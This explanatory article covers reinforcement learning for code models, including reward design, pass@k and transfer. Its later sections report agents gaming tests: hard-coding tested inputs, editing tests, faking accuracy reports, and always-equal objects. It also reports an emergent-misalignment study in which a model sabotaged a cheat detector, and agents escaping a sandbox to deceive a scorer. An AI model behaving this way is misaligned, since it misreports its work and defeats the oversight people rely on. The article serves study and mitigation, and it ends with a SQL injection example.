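*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) lists CodeRL (2022) and PPOCoder (2023) among the early examples. Both ran the programs a model wrote and used the results to adjust the model. This kind of training usually needed a second model to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which appeared in 2024, replaced the second model with a comparison of several programs written for the same problem. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its R1 model on mathematics and short programs, and other developers moved on to whole repositories. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for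 LLMs* (2025) describes one of these efforts, Qwen3-Coder, which was trained in 20,000 environments running in parallel.

### One update, step by step

For each problem, GRPO has the model write a group of programs and runs the tests on all of them. Each program then gets an advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative one less likely.

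Suppose the model writes eight versions of the customer lookup and two pass every test. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The update applies a program's advantage to all of its tokens, so it also encourages a useless comment in a passing program and discourages the correct lines in a failing one. The tokens that affect the test results stand out only over many groups.

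If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

When each program has a probability q of passing, the chance of such a silent group is

$$q^8 + (1-q)^8$$

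This is less than 1 percent at q = 0.5. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that it is 43 percent at q = 0.1 and 66 percent at q = 0.05. With pass/fail training, the model therefore learns least from the problems where it most needs to improve.

### Partial credit

An obvious fix is to reward the fraction of tests that a program passes. Suppose the lookup has twelve tests, and three of them use addresses that belong to no customer. A program that fails only on the two tests with capital letters scores 10/12. This one scores 3/12:

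```python
def find_customer(email):
    return None
```

Under a pass/fail reward, both programs get zero. With partial credit, the first gets a higher advantage, which is what the shop wants. But if the other seven programs in the group all crash, the function that always returns `None` scores highest, and the update makes the model more likely to write it.

Partial credit seems to help more than it hurts. *CodePivot* (2026) compared four rewards for training a model to translate Python into nine other languages. A reward that gave generous credit for partly correct programs did best overall, with an average pass@1 of 64.67 percent, and came first in seven of the nine languages.

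Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues tried to make the reward more precise by assigning it to individual tokens. A grammar checker and a linter (a tool that flags suspicious code) can locate a problem exactly, so the system applies the penalty there. Test results don't show where a problem is, so the system spreads that part of the reward evenly over the program. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MBPP rose from 46.0 to 65.3 percent. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model with ordinary rewards, so the gain may have little to do with the token-level scoring.

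### Do the programs have to run?

Running tests is slow, and a developer may not have any. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared test results with four rewards that don't require running the program. These were based on the format of the answer, whether the code had valid syntax, whether a static checker found errors, and how closely the code resembled a reference solution. They trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which write a rough version of the whole program and refine it instead of writing from left to right.

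Each cell below gives pass@1 on HumanEval, then on the harder LiveCodeBench, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Test results | Static checking | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 / 29.7 | 91.5 / 29.1 | 85.4 / 30.0 | 89.6 / 29.5 |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8 / 33.4 | 84.8 / 33.6 | 85.4 / 33.7 | 84.1 / 33.2 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 / 13.4 | 59.1 / 12.3 | 67.7 / 15.5 | 49.4 / 10.0 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 / 17.4 | 68.3 / 19.9 | 73.8 / 18.9 | 66.5 / 16.7 |

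Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to tests, because it did better on three of the four models and cut training time by up to half. But the differences are small. On HumanEval, Seed-Coder's advantage from static checking is one problem out of 164, and Qwen2.5-Coder's gain from tests is five. The researchers also deliberately trained on hard problems, where most programs fail and a test-based reward provides the least information. None of the five rewards moved either left-to-right model by more than two points on LiveCodeBench, so the study is stronger evidence that short training runs on small models achieve little than it is that one reward beats another.

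Rewarding valid syntax alone can make a model worse because the check is so weak. A function that always returns `None` is valid Python, so it would earn the full reward. DiffuCoder got worse on all five benchmarks with this reward, losing 16 points on HumanEval. Adding several rewards together also hurt the model. It scored 47.6 percent on HumanEval with format and test rewards combined, but 64.6 percent when the researchers introduced rewards for format, syntax, static checking and tests one after another.

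### Learned rewards

The study left out reward models, whose errors were a major concern in earlier work. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) found that a reward model was more reliable at some score levels than at others. Before each update, the researchers discarded programs whose scores were likely to be wrong. They reported improvements of 7.9 percent on HumanEval, 0.7 percent on MBPP and 10.0 percent on LeetCode contest problems, which made theirs the best model of its size at the time. The method matters less where good tests exist, because running the tests replaces the unreliable score.

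A newer result suggests that the choice of reward may matter less than it seems. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics problems with an answer checker. Neither kind of training used code tests, and the models were small and answered without extended reasoning. Still, if chat training can improve a model's code, part of the gain from test-based training probably isn't specific to the tests. Training may mostly bring out ability the model already had, which is the elicitation view Lambert describes.

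### Learning to use test feedback

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also trains models to use test results while they are working. The model gets up to three attempts at a contest problem. After each attempt, the system runs a few public tests and, if any fail, adds the errors to the conversation and asks for a new version. A larger set of private tests then decides the reward, which is 1 if the final program passes everything and −1 if it doesn't. The model is also penalized 0.2 for a response without valid code and, as usual, for drifting too far from the original model. Without private tests, the model could earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the error messages into its program.

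The researchers trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 12,700 problems from CodeContests and tested them on 165 others. The table compares three attempts made with feedback to three programs written independently, so every score is based on three programs.

| Model | Independent programs (%) | Attempts with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 8B, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
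| 70B, before training | 26.2 | 27.5 |
| 70B, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, feedback barely helped. The larger model gained about a point from it, and the smaller one did slightly worse than when it wrote independent programs. Both often resubmitted nearly the same program. After training, feedback raised the larger model's score by about ten points and the smaller one's by about six. The smaller model became worse at writing programs without feedback, so all of its improvement came from better repairs.

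To check that the models were using the error messages, Gehring and colleagues replaced them with errors from an unrelated problem. Repairs became much less successful. A model that just tried something different each time would have been affected less.

The models are old, and current coding agents would easily beat these scores. But the result helps explain why agents improved so much once developers trained them on complete attempts, because being able to run the tests is of limited use to a model that can't respond effectively when they fail.

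### A training run on repository tasks

Mehta and colleagues trained a far larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code, on tasks much closer to a developer's work. Of these, 1,000 required changing a real repository and 700 required producing a result in a command-line environment. The researchers work at Surge AI, which created the tasks, so they had an interest in showing that such tasks are useful.

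Their reward gives partial credit but discourages agents from breaking working code. A repository task has hidden tests for the requested change and other tests for existing behaviour. The reward is the fraction of hidden tests that pass, or zero if any of the other tests fail. An agent that passes 3 of 12 hidden tests and breaks nothing gets 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 existing tests gets zero.

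| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs in real projects) | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (harder command-line work) | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (revision of version 3) | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (complete systems) | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

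Scores rose on all six benchmarks, four of which came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks. The 20-point rise on SWE-Marathon amounts to four more tasks solved, and neither that gain nor the one on SWE-Bench Pro is statistically significant by itself. The researchers also ran each benchmark only once and took two of the baseline scores from public leaderboards. Taken together, however, the gains are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

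The untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature, and 84 percent of failed attempts broke nothing that had worked before. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification said and passed every test.

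In another task, default values had to work for both named and anonymous functions. The untrained model wrote code that handled only anonymous functions and tested it only on those. After training, the model started with the named example in the specification. Mehta and colleagues think that training taught the model to finish and check its work rather than giving it new knowledge. Their examples come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so the examples can't show how often these habits failed to help. The median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98 after training.

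There was only one training run, so it isn't clear how much the partial credit contributed. A pass/fail reward on the same tasks might have worked nearly as well, or it might have provided no training signal for most groups.

### New ability, or more reliable use of old ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this kind of training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, before and after training. If training adds new ability, the trained model should score higher than the original however many attempts each gets.

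For code, they tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on 12,000 contest problems with a pass/fail reward. On LiveCodeBench, training raised pass@1 from 23.8 to 28.1 percent. With 128 attempts per problem, however, the original model solved about 50 percent and the trained one only 42.8 percent. The original model's score was still climbing steeply at that point, while the trained model's had begun to level off.

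The researchers list which of about fifty consecutive problems each model solved. The original model solved 23 of them at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23, plus one that the original had not.

A better average can go together with a narrower range. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1, and that training changes these to 0.9 and 0. The average over the two problems is then:

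| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The trained model is clearly better with a single attempt. The original model is ahead from three attempts on, because it will eventually solve the second problem, which the trained model never solves.

GRPO is more likely to cause this loss on new problems than on training problems, where it normally reinforces rare successes. At a success rate of 0.1, more than half of all groups of eight contain at least one correct program, and GRPO gives that program a large positive advantage. But if one approach works for most of the training problems, the model may come to use it almost every time, even on a new problem that needs an approach it used to try occasionally. Yue and colleagues attribute the narrowing to this loss of variety. In their mathematics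 experiments, more training made the narrowing worse. Between steps 150 and 450, the share of test problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25.1 to 28.3 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 68.3 to 63.9 percent.

The trained model is still more reliable for a developer who asks once and uses the answer. The original model's advantage helps only someone who can generate 128 programs and tell which is right.

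### Evidence on the other side

In the RLEF experiment, the original model did not catch up with the trained one. When the system could generate 100 programs and submit ten of them, training raised the larger model's score from 50.3 to 54.5 percent. This gain of 4.2 points is much smaller than the 12.6 points gained with three attempts, and Gehring and colleagues also interpret the smaller gain as a sign of less varied output. RLEF training differed in teaching the model to respond to errors, which Yue and colleagues suggest as a possible way past the limit.

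Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) respond more directly in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argue that ordinary training can't extend a model's range because the problems that could teach it the most fall in the silent groups and have no effect.

Their method gives the model 256 attempts at every problem to find those it barely solves or narrowly fails to solve. A stronger model then writes worked solutions for 20 of these problems, and the weaker model trains on the solutions before reinforcement learning continues. The researchers repeated this cycle three times. Across five models, the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary test-based training lowered it by 0.5 points.

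This result supports the original finding as much as it challenges it. Ordinary training again failed to extend the range of problems the models could solve, and the method that succeeded used solutions from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues had already reported that learning from a stronger model's solutions can add new ability. The experiments covered only mathematics, where a model can sometimes guess the right number in 256 attempts. Guessing a program that passes every test is much harder, so the result would be stronger evidence if it held for code. Cai and colleagues also cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend what a model could solve.

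The repository run also doesn't establish whether training gave the model new abilities. Kimi K2.7 Code solved 1 of 74 tasks on Terminal-Bench 3 before training and 8 of the 66 with valid runs afterwards. However, each model had only one attempt per task, and the original might have solved the same eight if it had been given a hundred.

A decisive experiment would be to train a large model for a long time on test results alone, with no solutions from stronger models in the training data. The original and trained models would then each get hundreds of attempts at each of a set of programming problems published after the training. If the trained model solved many problems that the original never solved, and failed on few that the original had solved, training would have given it new abilities.

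Even that answer would depend on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 12 percent chance of solving it within 128 attempts and a 63 percent chance within 1,000. No developer could use an ability that appears so rarely, even if enough attempts could suggest that the model had it all along. For reliability, raising the success rate from 0.1 percent to 50 percent is as good as teaching the model something new.

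### From contests to other kinds of programming

Most early test-based training used contest problems, because they come with tests. Some of what a model learns from these problems carries over to other short exercises. After RLEF training on contest problems, the larger Llama model rose from 75.0 to 80.4 percent on HumanEval+ and from 70.2 to 72.2 percent on MBPP+. Both gains are well below its 12.6-point gain on contest problems.

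None of these studies trained a model on contest problems and tested it in a repository. A contest program reads input and prints an answer, so a model trained on such programs gets no practice finding the right file or preserving existing behaviour. The closest evidence, from long tasks, suggests that improvement comes from work habits rather than subject matter. Mehta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by their group in which training on long office tasks, with no programming, raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5 to 26.3 percent.

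Improvement in one programming language may not transfer to another. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on contest problems in one language and tested it in another. Training in Go, PHP or Ruby steadily improved the model in that language. Training in any of ten other languages improved its performance in those three little on average and sometimes made it worse. A programmer who learns a new algorithm in Python can usually write it in Ruby, but what the model learned was apparently more specific to the language it was trained in.

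The researchers suspected that the model had never learned to connect equivalent programs in different languages. Few programs exist in both Ruby and C++, whereas web pages often exist in several human languages. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,111 problems with solutions in eight languages. Reinforcement learning in C++ then carried over better to Go, PHP and Ruby, which were not among the eight. Fine-tuning on eight languages without matching solutions also helped, but less.

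For contest problems, a developer who wants a model to write better Ruby can simply train it in Ruby, because the tests only compare a program's output with the expected output and so work for any language. Wu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Transfer between languages matters more when the training data is tied to one language, for example when a model learns to judge whether an existing program is correct. The researchers tested only one family of small models without extended reasoning, so larger models may transfer better.

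### Correct programs that are still slow

Two database lookups can return the same customer even though one checks every record and the other goes straight to the right one. If the reward depends only on the result, both earn the same reward. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects program speed. They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks, each with a simple working program and a fast one by an expert, then tested it on 306 other tasks.

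With a pass/fail reward for correctness, the share of the model's programs that were correct rose from 11.1 to 50.0 percent. But 36.6 percent of the correct programs were no faster than the simple version the model was supposed to improve on.

The researchers then added speed to the reward. Correct programs earn a score for how much of the gap between the simple program and the expert's they close:

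$$\frac{T_{\text{simple}} - T_{\text{model}}}{T_{\text{simple}} - T_{\text{expert}}}$$

The score can't go below 0 or above 1. If the simple program takes 10 seconds, the expert's takes 2 and the model's takes 4, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Running faster than the simple program adds 0.16, and matching the expert's speed adds another 0.10. Incorrect programs get between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether they compile, run and produce an answer. Every correct program gets at least 0.15, so even a slow one gets more than any incorrect program.

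| Reward | Correct (%) | Faster than the simple program (%) | At least as fast as the expert's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 |
| Running time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.7 |
| Full reward | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 |

The full reward produced slightly more correct programs than the correctness reward, and its programs were correct but no faster than the simple version on only 15.0 percent of the 306 test tasks. Rewarding running time alone did worse, because running time is uninformative until a program works and varies widely between tasks.

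The speed gains carried over only weakly to a second benchmark, EffiBench-X. On problems that the model solved both before and after training, its programs ran 3.9 percent faster on average, and Jing and colleagues did not show that this difference was statistically significant. The share of correct programs hardly changed on EffiBench-X, although it had nearly quintupled on the first benchmark. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from learning what the first benchmark's tasks required. Performance feedback can teach a model to write faster code for familiar tasks, but there is little evidence so far that it teaches the model to write faster code in general.

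### Reworded and misleading prompts

Using test results as the reward might also leave a model sensitive to how a problem is worded. If each training problem appears in only one wording, the reward doesn't depend on whether the model would solve the same problem in another.

No published benchmark appears to measure how robust a code model is to reworded prompts both before and after ordinary test-based training. ReCode, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes, could be used for this comparison. It changes the descriptions, function names and layout of HumanEval and MBPP problems and scores a model on its worst results across the variants. Its published results compare older models with one another, so they don't isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

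*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) comes closer. It applies three kinds of noise to each of three problem sets, creating nine noisy benchmarks, and uses GRPO to adapt a model to noisy prompts at the time of use. Because this is a method for making models more robust, it leaves open what happens to robustness when developers train only for correct code.

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) found that models were least robust before fine-tuning, moderately robust after fine-tuning on normal prompts, and most robust after fine-tuning on deliberately altered ones. Training may thus improve robustness somewhat as a side effect, but much more if the data varies the wording. The same could be true of test-based training, where a developer could present each problem in several wordings without changing the tests.

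The repository run also provides some indirect evidence. Mehta and colleagues trained their model with one simple set of tools and instructions, but tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon with two others, which had different prompts and commands. Scores rose on both, so the model had not merely adapted to the instructions it saw in training. This is reassuring about changes to the software around the model, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a misleading request, such as a bug report that blames the wrong function. If the tests check the actual fault, training should reward a model for looking beyond the report, but only if some training tasks include incorrect reports.

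## Agents that pass tests without doing the task

A test suite fixes the right answer for a few inputs and leaves every other input open. Suppose the online shop charges 5 euros for shipping, but orders of 50 euros or more ship free. A developer asks for a function that returns the shipping cost and supplies two tests:

```python
assert shipping(20) == 5
assert shipping(80) == 0
```

This function passes both:

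```python
def shipping(total):
    if total == 80:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A customer who orders goods worth 60 euros now pays for shipping that should be free. A program from a model that misread the limit as 75 euros would also pass the tests. If these tests decide the reward in training, both wrong programs get the same reward as the correct one.

The function above special-cases a tested input. An agent that can write to the project's files could instead edit the tests, for example by changing the second expected value to 5. It could also report a success that did not occur. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a case where DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare some data, train a small model on it and report the model's accuracy. The agent read the script that would check its work and found that it checked only for a model file and three numbers in a report. The agent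 then made up plausible numbers, saved an empty model file and passed every automated check.

Test-based training reinforces rare successes most strongly. A program that cheats can therefore be reinforced most on hard problems, where it may be the only one in its group to pass. This can happen only if the model can see or guess the tests, or tamper with whatever runs them.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

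When an agent passes a normal benchmark task, someone has to read its code to find out whether it cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers used a language model to alter the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written request. Either one test requires a wrong value (the "one-off" version) or the tests require two different results for the same input (the "conflicting" version). The researchers removed altered SWE-bench tasks whose tests still passed with the original human fix or with no change to the code. That left 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of faults in real projects, and they added 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

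The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the request, so the ideal score was zero. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off contest problems.

Some of the 76 percent may be misunderstandings. When a test conflicts with a bug report, a developer might reasonably trust the test, and some agents justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility". The 54 percent is harder to excuse, because no honest solution can pass contradictory tests, however the agent interprets the request.

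Suppose the shop's tests said that `shipping(80)` must equal both 0 and 5. An agent could return an object that claims to be equal to everything:

```python
class Cost(int):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

In one task, GPT-5 wrote an error code that counted as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how often the tests had called a function and changed the result on the second call. Neither trick changes the test file, so an instruction not to edit the tests doesn't rule them out. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their cheats.

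### Ability or training?

More capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, which could mean that the problem grows as models improve, but newer results suggest the opposite. The security company Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks that have a shortcut and measures the share of runs in which they take it, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, with the fuller ranking in Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

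| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The scenarios cover more than code tests. In one, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. Small differences in the table mean little, because each variant of a scenario ran only five times. A model that cheated in only one run would score 0.8 percent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

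The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is too large to be noise. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available and rarely cheat, so capable models don't inevitably cheat often. The gap probably comes from differences in how developers train their models, including how thoroughly they remove exploitable tasks from training. But the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this, and a weaker model may also take a shortcut because it can't solve the task properly.

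Thaman's results help separate the two explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved similar shares of tasks (88.5 and 87.9 percent), but on the standard tasks Opus never cheated, while o3 cheated in 11.8 percent of runs. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model. V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, cheated in 0.6 percent of runs. R1-Zero, whose later training used only reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 percent. All of their later training differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

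Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four gamed their instructions more often after the training, with increases of 32 to 170 percent. The rate roughly quadrupled on average on coding tasks and rose by 43 percent on other tasks. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because several of the models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat before the training.

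Training can also suppress cheating, though perhaps not completely. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, which kept the same shortcuts but raised the median length of an honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions. The rate for o3 rose to 19.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not cheated on the standard tasks, cheated in 1.2 percent of runs. The increase for Opus is too small to be significant by itself, but the pattern across models is significant.

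In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, agents cheated more on the altered versions of easy tasks. Both results fit the idea that agents cheat when cheating takes less work than the alternative. Thaman's harder tasks took more work to solve honestly but no more work to cheat on. ImpossibleBench's altered tasks can't be passed honestly, and cheating on the harder ones takes more work because the agent first has to understand a complicated project.

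Nobody has good figures for how often this happens in everyday use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 45 of which an automated classifier labelled as test tampering. The complaints are unverified, and users can only report cheating they notice.

### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

A model that learns to cheat on tests may start to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic researchers studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat, through extra training documents or its prompt, and then trained it on some of the coding environments Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending the program with the exit code for success before the tests could report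 a failure.

Other behaviour changed too, although the researchers had not trained for it. The model cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for cheating, it tried to weaken the detector in 12 percent of attempts. Thaman notes that these effects appeared only under some conditions and in some evaluations. The researchers had also taught the model the cheats and picked environments that allowed them, so the experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often ordinary training has the same result.

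Applying RLHF with ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. According to the researchers, a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to break them in general, and permission to cheat prevents it from learning this. Because the cheating remains, inoculation does not help a developer who just wants working code.

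Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

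According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged over 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

### Do better tests and instructions solve it?

Several of these studies found that fairly simple changes can greatly reduce cheating. The rates below are percentages. The first five rows come from the conflicting tasks in ImpossibleBench, and the last comes from the 13 models Thaman tested.

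| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, contest problems | 92 | 1 |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66 | 54 |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55 | 50 |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54 | 9 |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49 | 12 |
| Better-protected environment | Average of 13 models | 6.5 | 0.8 |

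The looser instructions told the model to write a function that met the description without changing the tests. The strictest version also told it to look for flawed tests and, if it found one, to stop rather than write code to pass it. This nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contest problems but made little difference in real projects, where a test that contradicts the description is harder to spot.

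The option to stop worked much better there, at least for OpenAI's models. Without it, an agent that pointed out a bad test received another failure message and had to continue, whereas the option let it end the run by submitting a fixed phrase. Claude Opus 4.1 used this option much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that letting models opt out helped some models and not others. It helped most in a task where one of several files was empty and models often invented an answer for it. Once the prompt told them to skip anything they couldn't solve, every model but Grok 4 invented an answer less than 3 percent of the time.

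Instructions against a specific cheat work only if the developer has anticipated that cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that their prompts named the exact exploit they were measuring, so similar prompts would probably be less effective in ordinary use.

Changes to the environment don't depend on the model following instructions. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating in ImpossibleBench close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they could no longer consult the tests. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that special-cased them. Thaman limited which files agents could read, protected the files used for scoring and verified each step of the work. With these protections, the models solved 82.8 percent of tasks, almost the same as the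 83.2 percent they solved before. The size of the reduction in cheating is a little uncertain, because the published cheating rates for the 13 models average 4.6 percent rather than 6.5.

These measures also suit training, where Gehring and colleagues' private tests already served the same purpose.

Catching cheats afterwards is less reliable. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read transcripts of successful cheats, the models flagged 86 to 89 percent of those on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent of those in larger projects. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also used contest problems and found that a language model was very good at recognising clear cases and that hidden tests added little. In Thaman's experiments, the model's visible reasoning explicitly justified 72 percent of the cheats. The agents usually described the shortcut as a sensible way to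 save time, so a monitor that looks for admissions of wrongdoing would miss many of them.

### Working patches that maintainers would reject

An agent can also pass every test without cheating and still write code that a project wouldn't accept. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

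The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict and inconsistent reviewers can be. To make this adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of these, so METR counted 68 percent as a perfect score, and a model with a merge rate of 34 percent would score 50. On this scale, the models' merge scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

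Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported fault, problems the tests should have caught. Anthropic's later models improved partly by writing cleaner code, and GPT-5 did noticeably worse at this.

METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR also expects better prompting to remove many of the problems, and the models tested are old by now. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, though a real project might have required them.

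Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI warns that tests taken from a project's history can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than any valid solution. In SWE-bench Verified, this seems to be a smaller problem than tests that accept bad code. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 faults. In training, though, an overly strict test would penalize a correct fix and reward a model for guessing details missing from the request.

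A reward based only on tests also doesn't encourage an agent to write maintainable code. A reward based on maintainers' decisions could, and it would be human feedback in the strict sense. But METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so a reward model trained on such decisions would learn from very noisy labels.

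## Whether gains in correctness carry over to security

One more test, for an order of 60 euros, would have caught the wrong shipping function. Security flaws are harder to catch this way, because developers usually test the inputs they expect from customers, while attackers send something else. Here is the online shop's customer lookup, written by joining strings:

```python
def find_customer(db, email):
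    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

For `ana@example.com`, the function returns Ana's record. For an unknown address, it returns nothing, as it should. But if someone types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address, the database receives this command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The second condition is always true, so the function returns every customer. This attack is called SQL injection. The usual fix is to send the address separately, so that the database never treats it as part of the command:

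```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

Both versions give the same result for almost every real email address, so ordinary tests rarely distinguish them. An address with an apostrophe, such as `o'neil@example.com`, would crash the unsafe version, but few developers would think to test one.

### Scoring the same program twice

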